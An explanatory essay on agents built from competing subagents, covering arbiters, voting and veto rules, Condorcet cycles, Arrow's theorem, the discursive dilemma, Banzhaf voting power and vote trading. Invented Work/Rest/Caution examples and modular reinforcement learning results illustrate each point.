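# How agents built from competing subagents fail, and how they might be designed not to

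## What is an agent made of voting subagents?

In psychology, robotics and artificial intelligence, a subagent model describes a single decision-maker, such as a person, an animal or a computer program, as a set of parts that pursue different goals and share control over its actions. The parts can disagree, but the whole has only one body or one output, so some mechanism must turn the disagreement into one action. Some writers use such models to explain why people act against plans they still endorse, and engineers use them to build machines that pursue several goals at once. In both uses, the whole can do something that none of its parts was pursuing.

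A *subagent* is a part of an agent that has its own aims or evaluations and some influence over what the whole agent does. It need not be intelligent. Kaj Sotala, who has written about such models of the human mind, says the parts may be quite passive, such as different sets of beliefs that one system consults in turn. For most purposes, a subagent can be just a table of numbers, and saying it "wants" an action means that the action has a high number in the table.

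The *arbiter* is the mechanism that turns the subagents' votes or bids into one action. It needs no aims of its own. It follows a *decision rule*, such as choosing the action with the most votes, the highest bid, or the largest weighted sum. A subagent's *voting weight* is the number of votes it has. The *ballot* is the set of actions that reach the arbiter, so even the best action cannot win if it isn't on the ballot. The *default action* is what the agent does when no proposal passes, which is often nothing.

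A subagent has a *veto* if it can stop a proposal whatever the others want. John Wentworth's essay *Why Subagents?* describes a committee in which every member has a veto, so a change goes through only if it lowers no member's utility. Such a committee, choosing between a pepperoni and a mushroom pizza, may keep whichever it already has, even if no member argued for keeping it.

### Where the idea comes from

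The idea that parts of a mind compete goes back at least to William James and Sigmund Freud, according to Humphrys's *The general form of a Society of Mind based on Reinforcement Learning*. Its computational form owes a good deal to a robot that stacked toy blocks. According to *Examining the Society of Mind* (Singh, 2003), Marvin Minsky, Seymour Papert and their students at MIT spent the late 1960s getting a camera and a mechanical hand to copy children's block structures, and found that no single method worked well alone. For example, vision could rarely make out an object's shape without help, so the program also needed knowledge of which objects were likely to be there. Minsky and Papert came to think that a mind had to be a crowd of specialised processes, whereas the usual view at the time was that a problem solver should be one "personality" exploring its options.

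Minsky (1977), in *Plain Talk About Neurodevelopmental Epistemology*, described the mind as an organised society of communicating agents, each very simple. The *Prologue* to his 1986 book *The Society of Mind* goes further and calls each part "mindless by itself". Minsky used "agent" for any component simple enough to understand, more like a subroutine than a person, and "agency" for a group of agents that together do something harder. Most subagents in the later literature are the size of his agencies. Sotala's *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans* reprints a passage in which Minsky recalls getting sleepy over a problem, imagining that a rival was about to solve it, and staying awake out of annoyance. He concluded that his agency for Work had used Anger to stop Sleep because it could not switch Sleep off directly.

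The agents in Minsky's theory don't vote. On Singh's account, mental activity in the theory comes down to turning agents on and off, and few people have tried to implement much of it. Minsky did have a rule for internal conflict, which Nygren's *Glossary of Terms* quotes from the book: the longer an agent's subordinates stay in conflict, the weaker that agent becomes against its own competitors, until others take over. In a later draft chapter of *The Emotion Machine*, Minsky (2005) makes a person's choice depend partly on which "sub-personalities" are active. A business self leans towards profit, for example, and a social self towards pleasing friends. This describes which subagents influence a choice more than how their preferences are combined.

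Robot builders worked out how to count subagents' votes. In Rodney Brooks's "subsumption architecture" of the 1980s, layers compete for control of one robot, and a layer that avoids obstacles takes over by default whenever the layer that looks for food is idle. Rosenblatt (1997), in *DAMN*, instead had modules vote on every possible action, so that several goals could count at once. Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Distributed Architecture for Mobile Navigation* describes the simplest version, in which each module votes for actions that serve its objectives and against those that do not, and an arbiter adds up the votes and chooses the action with the highest total. Voting on actions has an advantage over averaging the modules' commands, because if one module would pass a tree on the left and another on the right, the average would steer the robot into the tree.

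For speed, each module instead output the highest speed that met its own constraint, and the arbiter chose the lowest. Any one module could therefore slow the vehicle down, and the others could not overrule it, even together. The same vehicle thus used something like a weighted election for steering and something like a veto for speed, which is sensible enough when going too slowly does little harm and tipping over does a lot.

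In both systems somebody had to design the votes. Humphrys, in *W-learning*, tried to let the subagents learn them. His simulated robot gathers food, carries it to a nest and avoids predators, with one subagent for each job. Each learns by reinforcement learning, that is, from rewards, and each has its own reward. At every step each subagent proposes an action with a bid W, and the robot carries out the proposal with the highest bid. A subagent that loses then updates its bid:

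W ← (1 − α)W + α(P − A)

Here P is the reward the subagent predicted it would get if the robot obeyed it, A is the reward it actually got (including the future reward it now expects), and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The bid drifts towards the average reward the subagent loses when it is overruled. A subagent that does well under another subagent's control therefore ends up bidding little, even if its reward depends heavily on the outcome.

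The subagents could end up dividing the work neatly. In one evolved robot, the food subagent controlled nearly every state in which the robot was empty-handed. Once the robot picked something up, the food subagent's bids fell below zero and the nest subagent mostly took over, though the predator subagent won in some states. But this balance was sensitive to the size of the rewards, of which Humphrys tested 125 combinations. With rewards of 0.7 for food, 0.1 for the nest and 0.5 for shaking off a predator, the robot foraged 7.22 pieces of food per 100 steps. Raising only the predator reward, from 0.5 to 0.7, cut that to 0.37. The results did not change smoothly with the rewards (food at 0.5 and predators at 0.9 still brought in 3.79), and it would be unwise to infer a general rule from one small simulated world. Still, without giving any subagent a new goal, a modest change in one subagent's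 rewards nearly stopped the robot from doing its main job.

Work of this kind became known as modular reinforcement learning. Philosophers proposed a similar structure, the moral parliament, in which delegates for rival ethical theories bargain and vote on what an uncertain person should do. Sotala combined several such ideas to describe human minds. His *Sequence introduction* calls the single goal-directed agent a "leaky abstraction", a simplification that works until the hidden details matter, and mentions a toy model in which subagents vote to change what is in consciousness. In *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans* he treats akrasia, acting against one's own better judgement, as disagreement among subagents, some of which he calls protectors because they block whatever resembles a past disaster. Shard theory is a related guess that training leaves a network with many influences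 on its behaviour, each active in its own contexts, rather than one overall goal.

### Work, Rest and Caution

A small invented example lets us compare decision rules with everything else held fixed. A person has an essay to write, and three subagents share the decision about what to do: Work (voting weight 4), Rest (3), and Caution (2). Caution tries to avoid trouble, such as a bad draft that other people might see. Each subagent gives every action a value.

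| Action | Work (weight 4) | Rest (weight 3) | Caution (weight 2) | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write now | 10 | 0 | 3 | 46 |
| Rest | 0 | 10 | 4 | 38 |
| Short session | 6 | 6 | 5 | 52 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 2 | 6 | 18 |

"Do nothing" means sitting at the desk and neither writing nor properly resting. It is also the default action.

Suppose each subagent casts all its votes for its favourite action. Work casts 4 votes for "write now", Rest casts 3 for "rest", and Caution casts 2 for "do nothing". The agent writes now, with 4 of the 9 votes, which is less than a majority. Rest ranks writing now last, but that doesn't affect the result because each subagent votes only for its favourite.

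Suppose the arbiter instead multiplies each value by the subagent's weight and adds the results. The short session wins with 4 × 6 + 3 × 6 + 2 × 5 = 52, ahead of writing now at 46, resting at 38 and doing nothing at 18. No subagent ranks the short session first, so it received no votes under the previous rule. In a system like Humphrys's, where each subagent proposes only its favourite, it would not have been considered.

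Finally, suppose that every subagent may veto any action it likes less than doing nothing. Work values doing nothing at 0 and no action below that, so it vetoes nothing. Rest vetoes "write now", which it values at 0, against 2 for doing nothing. Caution values doing nothing at 6 and everything else at 5 or less, so it vetoes all three alternatives. The agent therefore does nothing, the worst of the four actions by the weighted sum, because of Caution, the subagent with the fewest votes. A subagent's weight can thus differ greatly from its *voting power*, meaning how often its vote changes the outcome.

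The three subagents had the same preferences each time. Changing only the voting rule led the agent to work a full session, settle on a compromise, or spend the evening at the desk doing nothing.

None of these rules is simply the right one. The weighted sum looks best here, but it depends on the three columns sharing a scale. Multiplying all of Rest's values by three leaves its order of preference unchanged, but "rest" then wins with 98 against 88 for the short session. The vote for favourites would not change. Somebody, or some training process, has to decide how much a 10 from Rest counts against a 10 from Work, because the values alone don't determine it.

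### One utility function, or a team?

An obvious objection is that there is no need to talk about subagents. A weighted sum of three columns is a utility function, U = 4 × Work + 3 × Rest + 2 × Caution, and an agent that maximises U is an ordinary agent that cares about three things.

The objection is correct for the weighted sum over a fixed table. An observer who saw only the choices could not tell the two descriptions apart. The subagents begin to matter when the arbiter uses another rule, such as the votes and vetoes above, or when each subagent makes its own forecast.

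The forecasts cause a less obvious problem. Suppose that the same choice will come up again in a minute, and that each subagent has to say what arriving there is worth. Work expects to get its way and answers 10. Rest expects to get its way and also answers 10, and Caution answers 6. The arbiter adds these up with the usual weights and gets 4 × 10 + 3 × 10 + 2 × 6 = 82. But the agent can take only one action when the minute is up, and the best one is worth 52. Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, give the general form. With w for a subagent's weight and Q for the value it puts on an action,

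sum of w × (that subagent's highest Q) ≥ highest value of (sum of w × Q)

The two sides are equal only if a single action is best for every subagent with a positive weight. Wherever the subagents disagree, the left side is too high. A single utility maximiser that planned correctly would use the right side. Laroche and colleagues call the faulty forecasts "egocentric" because each subagent evaluates the future as if it alone would choose the actions.

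Whether an agent that adds up its subagents' values acts optimally depends on how the subagents learn. Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, studied subagents that report values to a central arbitrator, which picks the action with the largest total. If each subagent uses Sarsa, a learning method that bases its estimates on what the agent actually does next, the whole agent reaches an optimal policy. If each uses Q-learning, which assumes the next action will be the best one for that subagent's own reward, the result is worse than optimal. So, depending on its design, an agent made of subagents can still behave exactly like one with a single utility function.

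Engineers accept the risk because splitting a task can make it manageable. Laroche and colleagues' test game, a small maze with fruit and two ghosts, has about 10²⁸ possible states, far too many to list. An advisor that handles only part of the game has much less to learn.

Unlike a team of independent agents, subagents share one body. Two robots that disagree can move in different directions, and a colleague who loses a vote can work on something else or resign. In Humphrys's robot, each of the three subagents suggests an action, the robot carries out one suggestion, and the result affects all three. Subagents may also be very narrow, whereas people are general-purpose, as Singh points out about Minsky's societies. Humphrys's food subagent, for example, cannot sense the nest. It can start earning rewards again only after the nest subagent gets the food delivered, and it has no way of working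 that out.

### What can go wrong

Work, Rest and Caution are enough to show most of the problems that need explaining. When all three vote for their favourites, "write now" wins, which is worth 3 to Caution. If Caution gives its 2 votes to "rest" instead, "rest" wins by 5 to 4, which is worth 4 to Caution. Rest and Caution have then formed a coalition, and as long as it holds, Work's votes make no difference, even though Work has the most.

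An action can also disappear before the votes are counted. If the short session is left off the ballot, the weighted sum picks "write now" with a score of 46, and the arbiter's scores would not show that a better option had existed. Under the veto rule, an agent can stall even with every option on the ballot. The inflated forecast of 82 could cause delay, because an agent that expects so much from the next minute has a reason to wait for it, and may have the same reason again when that minute is up.

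Someone then asks the person at the desk why the essay is not written, and the person answers, "I was too tired". Rest would give that sort of reason, but Caution vetoed the short session. Rest preferred the short session to doing nothing, by 6 to 2.

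## Why can consistent subagents add up to an inconsistent agent?

Work, Rest and Caution disagree with one another, but each is consistent on its own. Caution, for instance, prefers doing nothing to resting and resting to writing, and it also prefers doing nothing to writing. One might expect an arbiter that follows the majority to be just as consistent, and with the essay it is. If the arbiter puts the four actions to the vote two at a time, the short session beats writing now by 5 votes to 4, resting by 6 to 3 and doing nothing by 7 to 2. ("Write now", which won when each subagent voted only for its favourite, loses to all three of its rivals.)

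Now suppose the choice on another evening is between the essay, an overdue tax form and a film. Work prefers either task to the film. Rest finds the tax form even duller than the essay. Caution wants to avoid a fine, sees no danger in a film, and dreads the essay.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work (4 votes) | Essay | Tax form | Film |
| Rest (3 votes) | Film | Essay | Tax form |
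| Caution (2 votes) | Tax form | Film | Essay |

The essay beats the tax form by 7 votes to 2, the tax form beats the film by 6 to 3, and the film beats the essay by 5 to 4. The majority's preferences form a circle, called a *Condorcet cycle* after the Marquis de Condorcet, the French mathematician who described the problem in 1785. The unequal voting weights don't cause the cycle, because any two of these subagents outvote the third, and one vote each would give the same winners.

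To see the harm a cycle can do, suppose each subagent values its first choice at 10, its second at 5 and its third at 0, and loses 1 in wasted time whenever the agent changes plan. The agent is about to watch the film.

| Change of plan | Work | Rest | Caution | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film to tax form | +4 | −11 | +4 | passes 6–3 |
| Tax form to essay | +4 | +4 | −11 | passes 7–2 |
| Essay to film | −11 | +4 | +4 | passes 5–4 |
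| Whole lap | −3 | −3 | −3 | |

After one lap, the agent is back at the film and every subagent is 3 points worse off. A majority approved each change, but all nine subagents would have voted against the whole lap. Economists call this a money pump, because a trader could charge the agent a fee at every step and then start again.

The loss happens only if something keeps reopening the question and the subagents judge each change without looking ahead to the next. The pump also stops if each change costs more than 5, because then no subagent gains from any of them. The arbiter could stop after two votes, but then the order of the votes decides the result, because whichever option enters last wins. If the first vote is between the essay and the tax form, the essay wins and then loses to the film. If the first vote is between the film and the essay, the film wins and then loses to the tax form.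 The committee of vetoes in *Why Subagents?* is safe from this pump, because every change would leave some subagent worse off and that subagent would veto it, but the vetoes also leave some pairs of options unranked.

### Arrow's theorem

A designer might hope that some cleverer rule than majority voting would always turn consistent rankings into a consistent ranking. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no rule can do so while meeting a short list of other conditions:

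- The rule accepts any combination of consistent rankings.
- If every subagent prefers A to B, the agent prefers A to B. (This is the Pareto condition.)
- Whether the agent ranks A above B depends only on how the subagents rank A against B, and not on where they place some third option. (This is independence of irrelevant alternatives.)
- The agent's own ranking is consistent, so that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
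- No subagent is a dictator, whose preferences become the agent's whatever the others want.

With three or more options, the conditions cannot all hold. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies the theorem to language models that learn from many people's preferences. Any rule for combining those preferences that meets the other conditions must give one person all the authority.

Majority voting fails on consistency, as the example of the film and the tax form showed. Scoring by points avoids cycles but fails on independence. If a first place earns 2 points and a second place earns 1, multiplied by the subagent's voting weight, the essay gets 11 points and the film and the tax form get 8 each. If Work then moves the tax form from second place to last, the film gets 12 points and beats the essay, which still has 11, although no subagent has changed how it ranks those two. Work can therefore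 get the essay chosen by falsely ranking the tax form second.

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite showed in the 1970s that this problem affects every rule that has three or more possible outcomes and no dictator. Under any such rule, some voter will sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) presents their work and Arrow's as a single limit on designers. According to the paper, every way of combining preferences gives up one of the conditions, and designers usually don't state which one they have given up.

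### The same limit in modular agents

Bhat, Isbell and Mateas (2006), in *On the Difficulty of Modular Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Partial Programming*, applied social choice theory to agents made of learning subagents. They wanted different programmers to be able to write subagents separately, so that a designer could assemble a new agent from existing ones. Those subagents might well have conflicting goals, which the arbiter would have to reconcile.

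Simpkins and Isbell (2019) restate the argument in *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning*, treating the agent as a "society" of subagents and the choice of its action as social choice. The arbiter, which makes that choice, should handle any set of subagents, take an action that they all prefer, ignore irrelevant alternatives and not let any one subagent dictate the result. Its choice should also stay the same if all of one subagent's values are multiplied by some number, a condition called *scale invariance*. With three or more actions, no arbiter meets all five conditions.

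Scale invariance matters because these subagents report numbers, whereas Arrow's theorem is about rankings. The arbiter could in principle use the numbers to see that Rest's preference is strong and Work's is mild. But if it must ignore both the unit and the zero point of each subagent's values, it cannot make that comparison, and the numbers are little more help than rankings.

Disregarding the unit alone would be less damaging. Suppose no value is ever negative and the arbiter multiplies the subagents' values instead of adding them. In the essay example, leaving the voting weights aside, the short session scores 6 × 6 × 5 = 180 and every other action scores 0. Tripling Rest's values raises 180 to 540 and leaves the other scores at 0, so the short session still wins. But adding 20 to each of Work's values makes resting beat the short session by 800 to 780. Multiplication removes the need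 for a common unit, but each subagent's zero can't be arbitrary. Negative values, which are common in reinforcement learning, also make the method fail, because two large negative values multiply into a high score.

The impossibility result rules out a universal arbiter, one that could accept any subagents from any programmers, unaltered, and still meet every condition on the list. A good arbiter may well exist for a particular set of subagents. Bhat and his co-authors suggested dropping the ban on dictators and treating arbitration as a form of scheduling. Simpkins and Isbell describe the resulting arbiter as a "benevolent dictator", though Bhat's 2006 paper left open how it would choose.

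### Adding up the values

Many designers would reply that the arbiter should add the subagents' values. Totals cannot form a cycle, because if one is higher than a second and the second is higher than a third, the first is higher than the third. With the values from the money pump and the usual weights, the essay scores 55, and the tax form and the film score 40 each. The essay wins even though the film beats it in a straight vote, because Work prefers the essay by 10 points and has a weight of four, while Rest and Caution each prefer the film by only 5 points.

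Adding subagents' utilities also has theoretical support. John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that if a group and all its members maximise expected utility, and the group is indifferent whenever every member is, then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) extends the result to reinforcement learning, where an agent may face infinitely many possible histories. As a result, a rule such as "maximise the reward of the worst-off subagent" does not in general reduce to a single reward, though it does if the same subagent is always worst off.

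However, Harsanyi's theorem supplies neither the weights nor the common scale they need, as tripling Rest's values showed. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) considers an agent that divides its confidence between two moral theories and adds up their verdicts. If one theory measures value in "utils" and the other in "micro-utils", converting the units would fix the mismatch. But utilitarianism, which judges actions by their consequences, and a theory based on duties may have no common scale. The paper proposes adding up only the theories that are comparable and settling the remaining disagreements in some other way.

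Simpkins (2017), in *Integrating Reinforcement Learning into a Programming Language*, gives an example where the wrong scale is fatal. A rabbit has a wolf directly to its right and food just beyond the wolf. Its FindFood subagent gets a reward for reaching food and a small penalty for each hungry step. Its AvoidWolf subagent gets a reward for each safe step and a penalty for meeting the wolf.

| | Go right | Go left |
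|---|---|---|
| FindFood | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| AvoidWolf | −0.40 | 0.95 |
| Sum | 0.40 | 1.57 |
| Sum with FindFood's values × 10 | 7.60 | 7.15 |

(Simpkins prints 0.72, but his own formula gives 0.62, and the choice is the same either way.) At first the rabbit goes left and lives, but when FindFood's values are multiplied by ten, it goes right and walks into the wolf. FindFood prefers going right by only 0.18, whereas AvoidWolf prefers going left by 1.35, so multiplying FindFood's values by anything above 7.5 reverses the choice. FindFood has learned nothing new about food and would still act the same way on its own.

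Simpkins and Isbell tested the effect on a five-by-five grid, this time multiplying AvoidWolf's rewards by ten. They gave the agent 1 point for a step on which it found food, 0.5 for a safe step without food, and 0 for meeting the wolf. After the change, an agent that added up its subagents' values settled at a lower score. They published learning curves but no numbers, so the size of the drop is hard to state. The score fell because the agent learns the best policy for the total of its subagents' rewards, and in the new total the wolf counted ten times as much. The agent's choices were still consistent, but they gave too much weight to avoiding the wolf. The inflated forecasts described earlier were not the cause, because these subagents used Sarsa, which Russell and Zimdars showed avoids them.

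The proposed remedy, an algorithm called Arbi-Q, uses an arbiter that does not use the subagents' values. The arbiter has its own reward, and it can only choose which subagent is in control. It learns to choose AvoidWolf when the wolf is near and FindFood when the wolf is far away. Multiplying AvoidWolf's rewards by ten did not reduce Arbi-Q's score, because the change in scale does not affect which action AvoidWolf ranks highest.

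Simpkins and Isbell describe this as giving up the ban on dictators, and say that by Arrow's theorem the other conditions will still hold. That doesn't follow, because the theorem shows only that the conditions cannot all hold together. Unanimity does still hold, because if all the subagents favour the same action, the agent takes it whichever one is in charge.

The comparison also favoured Arbi-Q, because its arbiter learned from the same score that Simpkins and Isbell used to judge both agents, while the adding agent learned only from its subagents' rewards. And somebody still had to decide that food is worth 1 and a safe step 0.5, which is a judgement about how much eating matters relative to staying alive. Arbi-Q moves that judgement from the subagents' scales into the arbiter's reward, so the designer can add a subagent from elsewhere without rewriting the others.

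Arbi-Q has another drawback, which Simpkins and Isbell acknowledge: the agent can only take an action that some subagent ranks first. With Work, Rest and Caution, it would never choose the short session. In *Action Selection For Composable Modular Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Gupta, Anand and colleagues (2021) tried to let the agent compromise while still tolerating subagents whose values are on different scales. Their arbiter adds up the subagents' values, but learns from an overall reward how much weight to give each subagent in each state. They tested it in a rabbit world, on a simulated racetrack and on the Atari game Qbert.

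With mismatched scales, their arbiter did better than both Arbi-Q and an agent that added the values with equal weights. The scales didn't affect Arbi-Q, as its inventors had claimed, but it learned slowly and ended up with worse policies even when the scales matched. In this world the predator nearly always follows the rabbit, so the rabbit is in danger if FindFood's counterpart has full control and goes hungry if the other subagent does.

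Gupta and colleagues deliberately chose mismatched scales on which plain addition did badly, so their results don't show how often a mismatch causes harm. Their adding agent also used Q-learning, so the inflated forecasts were a second source of error. On Qbert, though, plain addition did poorly even with matched scales and long training. Gupta and colleagues think this is because a subagent's importance changes from moment to moment in that game, while plain addition gives it the same weight throughout.

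### When the subagents vote on reasons

A common scale would not prevent every kind of inconsistency. Subagents may also disagree about facts, and an agent may need to combine several yes-or-no judgements before it acts. Suppose Work, Caution and Rest vote on two premises and a conclusion. All three agree that the agent should work tonight if both premises are true, and otherwise should not.

| | "The deadline matters" | "The draft can be finished tonight" | "So work tonight" |
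|---|---|---|---|
| Work (4 votes) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Caution (2 votes) | Yes | No | No |
| Rest (3 votes) | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes, 6–3 | Yes, 7–2 | No, 5–4 |

Every subagent reasons correctly from its own views, but the agent as a whole accepts both premises and rejects what follows from them. This is the *discursive dilemma*. It arises because a different majority supports each premise, and Work is the only subagent in both majorities.

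List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, credit legal scholars with noticing the problem in courts with several judges. A defendant is liable if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. A majority of the judges may find that there was a contract, and a different majority that the defendant's behaviour would have broken it, while most of them find the defendant not liable. In a more extreme example from the paper, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Each of three premises has majority support: that the danger is serious, that the device would work, and that the loss of pay is bearable. But each employee rejects a different one, so all three vote against the purchase.

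List and Pettit proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. They considered rules that accept any combination of rational individual judgements, treat all individuals alike (anonymity) and treat all propositions alike (systematicity). No such rule always produces a group view that is complete, contains no contradictions and includes everything that follows from it.

The three subagents show why, if each has one vote. Under anonymity and systematicity, the agent's view of a proposition can depend only on how many subagents accept it. Two subagents accept each premise, but only one accepts that both are true, and the other two deny it. The agent therefore contradicts itself whether or not two votes are enough. If they are, it accepts each premise but denies that both are true. If they are not, it rejects each premise, and the denial that both are true also fails. Because the agent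 has to take some view, it then accepts that both are true, with only one vote in favor.

The theorem resembles Arrow's, and a companion paper with the same main title, *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2004), compares it with established results on preferences. But the theorem covers only yes-or-no judgements. An arbiter that treated the shares of the vote as probabilities would put the chance that the deadline matters at 67 per cent, that the draft is feasible at 78 per cent, and that both are true at 44 per cent. Those figures are coherent, and the contradiction appears only when the arbiter rounds each of them to yes or no. An agent must round at some point in order to act, but it could do so once, when choosing the action, instead of at every step of the reasoning.

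For agents that do need definite judgements, List and Pettit describe several ways to avoid inconsistency, each of which relaxes one of the conditions. The group can vote on the premises and accept the conclusion that follows, but then the agent works tonight against the wishes of two of its three subagents. The group must also agree on which propositions are the premises, and people often disagree about that. Another option is to give one member authority to settle contradictions.

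The agent could instead require a larger majority and leave some questions open. With three propositions, requiring more than two-thirds of the vote guarantees that the accepted judgements are consistent with one another. In the example, only "the draft can be finished tonight" passes, with 7 votes out of 9, and the agent has no view on whether to work. List and Pettit warn that a group that insists on broad agreement may end up in "suspended animation".

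The dilemma does not arise if an odd number of members can stand in a row so that, on every question, those who answer yes are all on one side and those who answer no are all on the other. The majority then always agrees with the member in the middle, whose views are consistent. Work, Caution and Rest cannot form such a row, because whichever of them stands in the middle disagrees with both of the others on some question.

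### Weakness of will

The votes can take place months apart. List and Pettit imagine a political party that resolves in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it has to decide whether to cut other spending. Its earlier decisions limit what it can consistently choose, but a majority may vote for something outside those limits. Pettit (2003) argues in *Groups with Minds of Their Own* that any group that avows purposes will face the dilemma and must resolve it by being rational as a group, which the rationality of its members does not ensure.

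A group that tries to do this may fail. *Akrasia, collective and individual*, also by Pettit, asks what a group must be like before it can show akrasia, or weakness of will, and how it could achieve self-control. Pettit then turns to individuals, following Plato's comparison of the soul with a city. He describes akrasia as "a sort of constitutional disorder", in which an agent falls short of the unity it claims for itself. Silver (2024), in *Corporate Weakness of Will*, notes that philosophers have discussed this failure much less in corporations than in people.

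Applied to the essay, Pettit's idea implies that the person may be weak-willed even though none of the subagents is. Rest and Caution both think the person should not work tonight, and both vote that way. The person accepts that the deadline matters and that there is enough time tonight, but still does not work.

Ordinary akrasia is not quite like this, however. Weak-willed people usually accept the conclusion as well as the premises. They think they ought to work tonight, but they don't. The agent in the table votes the conclusion down. To produce ordinary akrasia, a person would have to use two decision rules at once, forming an opinion by reasoning from the accepted premises but choosing an action by a direct vote.

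This differs from Sotala's explanation, in which a protector blocks the action. Sotala's version needs only one disputed question, whereas Pettit's needs several connected questions and an agent that has committed itself on them. The two explanations suggest different remedies for someone trying to get the essay written. If Caution is blocking the work out of fear, the person needs to address that fear. If the problem is how the votes combine, the person could resolve to act on whatever follows from the accepted premises, without changing Caution. A party can check its minutes to see how its members voted on each question, but nobody has such a record for the parts of a person, so Pettit's account remains an analogy for individuals.

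## How do coalitions form and shut other subagents out?

When Caution adds its 2 votes to Rest's 3, the person with the essay rests, and Work's 4 votes make no difference. How often a subagent decides the outcome depends on which subagents vote together and on the *quota*, the number of votes a proposal needs to pass, as well as on its own votes. Work may therefore not decide the outcome about twice as often as Caution, even though it has twice as many votes.

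### Voting weight and voting power

The *Banzhaf index* measures voting power. It is named after John Banzhaf, although Lionel Penrose described it earlier, in 1946. A member is *critical* to a coalition if the coalition has enough votes to pass a proposal with that member but not without it. A subagent's index is the number of coalitions to which it is critical, divided by the sum of those numbers for all subagents.

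With a quota of 6, Work and Rest can pass a proposal with their 7 votes, Work and Caution can with 6, and all three can with 9. Rest and Caution can't, because they have only 5. Both members of each winning pair are critical. In the coalition of all three, only Work is critical. If it leaves, 5 votes remain, which is too few, but 6 remain if Rest leaves and 7 if Caution leaves. Work is therefore critical three times and Rest and Caution once each, which gives indices of 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5. The same method works for the other quotas.

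| Quota | Who can pass a proposal | Work (4) | Rest (3) | Caution (2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Any two, or all three | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 6 | Work with at least one other | 3/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| 7 | Work and Rest, with or without Caution | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 8 | Only all three | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Under simple majority rule, with a quota of 5, Caution has as much power as Work. Raising the quota to 6 gives Work a veto. At 7, Caution's 2 votes can never change the outcome.

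The index gives each subagent's share of the voting power, but not how often its vote is decisive. At a quota of 5, each subagent's vote is decisive in two of the four ways the other two can vote, compared with only one at a quota of 8. Of the eight possible combinations of yes and no votes, four pass a proposal at a quota of 5 and only one does at 8.

Power also changes in jumps as voting weights shift. If one of Caution's votes goes to Rest, the weights become 4, 4 and 1, but the balance of power stays the same under majority rule because any two subagents can still outvote the third. If the vote goes to Work instead, the weights become 5, 3 and 1, and Work can pass anything alone. If training slowly shifted the weights, an agent's behaviour could stay the same for a long time until one subagent gained control in a single step.

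The gap between weight and power also appears in the moral parliament. In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) imagine a diner, Kira, who divides 100 delegates among four views about eating animals, in groups of 40, 30, 20 and 10. If a proposal needs 51 votes, the groups' Banzhaf indices are 5/12, 3/12, 3/12 and 1/12. The group of 30 has no more power than the group of 20, because either can give the largest group a majority, and neither can form a majority without the largest group unless the other joins.

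### Permanent majorities

These figures are based on the assumption that every combination of votes is equally likely, but real subagents may agree much more often. Under majority rule, Work's vote is decisive only when Rest and Caution disagree, which is half the time under that assumption. If they agree on 90 per cent of proposals, Work decides the other 10 per cent. If they always agree, Work decides none, although its weight and the quota have not changed.

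Newberry and Ord say that under ordinary voting, a group with more than half the votes is a "dictatorship by majority". An agent controlled by such a group would seem from outside to have only the majority's aims. Work would still evaluate every action and cast its 4 votes, but the agent's choices would not show this until Rest and Caution disagreed.

It is less obvious why a majority would stay together. Suppose the weekend has ten free hours, and each subagent wants as many as possible for its own purposes. Caution, for example, would spend them checking old work for mistakes. Work and Rest agree to take five hours each. Caution then offers Rest six hours and keeps four, and the two outvote Work. Work now has nothing, so it offers Caution an even split. Caution gains an hour by accepting, and Rest is left out.

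This can happen to any division, because some subagent must have some of the hours and the other two can always vote to take them and share them out. In game theory, the *core* is the set of divisions that no coalition can overturn, and here it is empty. This cycle arises whenever three subagents divide something by majority vote and each wants more for itself, whereas the Condorcet cycle with the film and the tax form required particular preferences.

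A higher quota changes the result. At a quota of 6, nothing passes without Work, so Work can take hours from one of the others by offering a share to the third. If Rest has two hours, for example, Work can offer Caution one of them and take the other. The only stable division therefore gives Work all ten. At 7, Work and Rest can stop each other from taking more, but together they can take anything Caution has, so the stable divisions are those that leave Caution with nothing. At 8, every division is stable, because any change needs all three votes and nobody will vote to lose hours. Stability thus depends on vetoes, and a subagent with no voting power gets nothing in any stable division.

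With a quota of 5, Rest and Caution could form a permanent majority if they want the same things on most questions, have a binding agreement, or have learned to vote alike. Otherwise, Work can break up their coalition by making one of them a better offer.

### Trading votes

Subagents can also exchange support on separate questions. Suppose each of three subagents has two small proposals, such as one more email for Work or one more episode for Rest. Each proposal is worth 3 to the subagent that makes it and −2 to each of the others. If everyone votes honestly, all six proposals fail.

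Work and Rest can do better if Work votes for one of Rest's proposals and Rest votes for one of Work's. Each gains 3 from its own proposal and loses 2 from the other's, while Caution, which had no part in the deal, loses 2 on each proposal. But the other pairs can make the same kind of deal with the remaining proposals.

| Trade | Work | Rest | Caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work and Rest | +1 | +1 | −4 |
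| Rest and Caution | −4 | +1 | +1 |
| Work and Caution | +1 | −4 | +1 |
| All three trades | −2 | −2 | −2 |

Every trade benefits both subagents that make it, but all three end up worse off than if nobody had traded. The political scientists William Riker and Steven Brams described this paradox in 1973. A subagent does not help itself by being the only one to refuse. If Caution stays out while Work and Rest trade, it loses 4 instead of the 2 it loses when all three trade. All three would gain from a ban on trading, but none of them can impose it alone.

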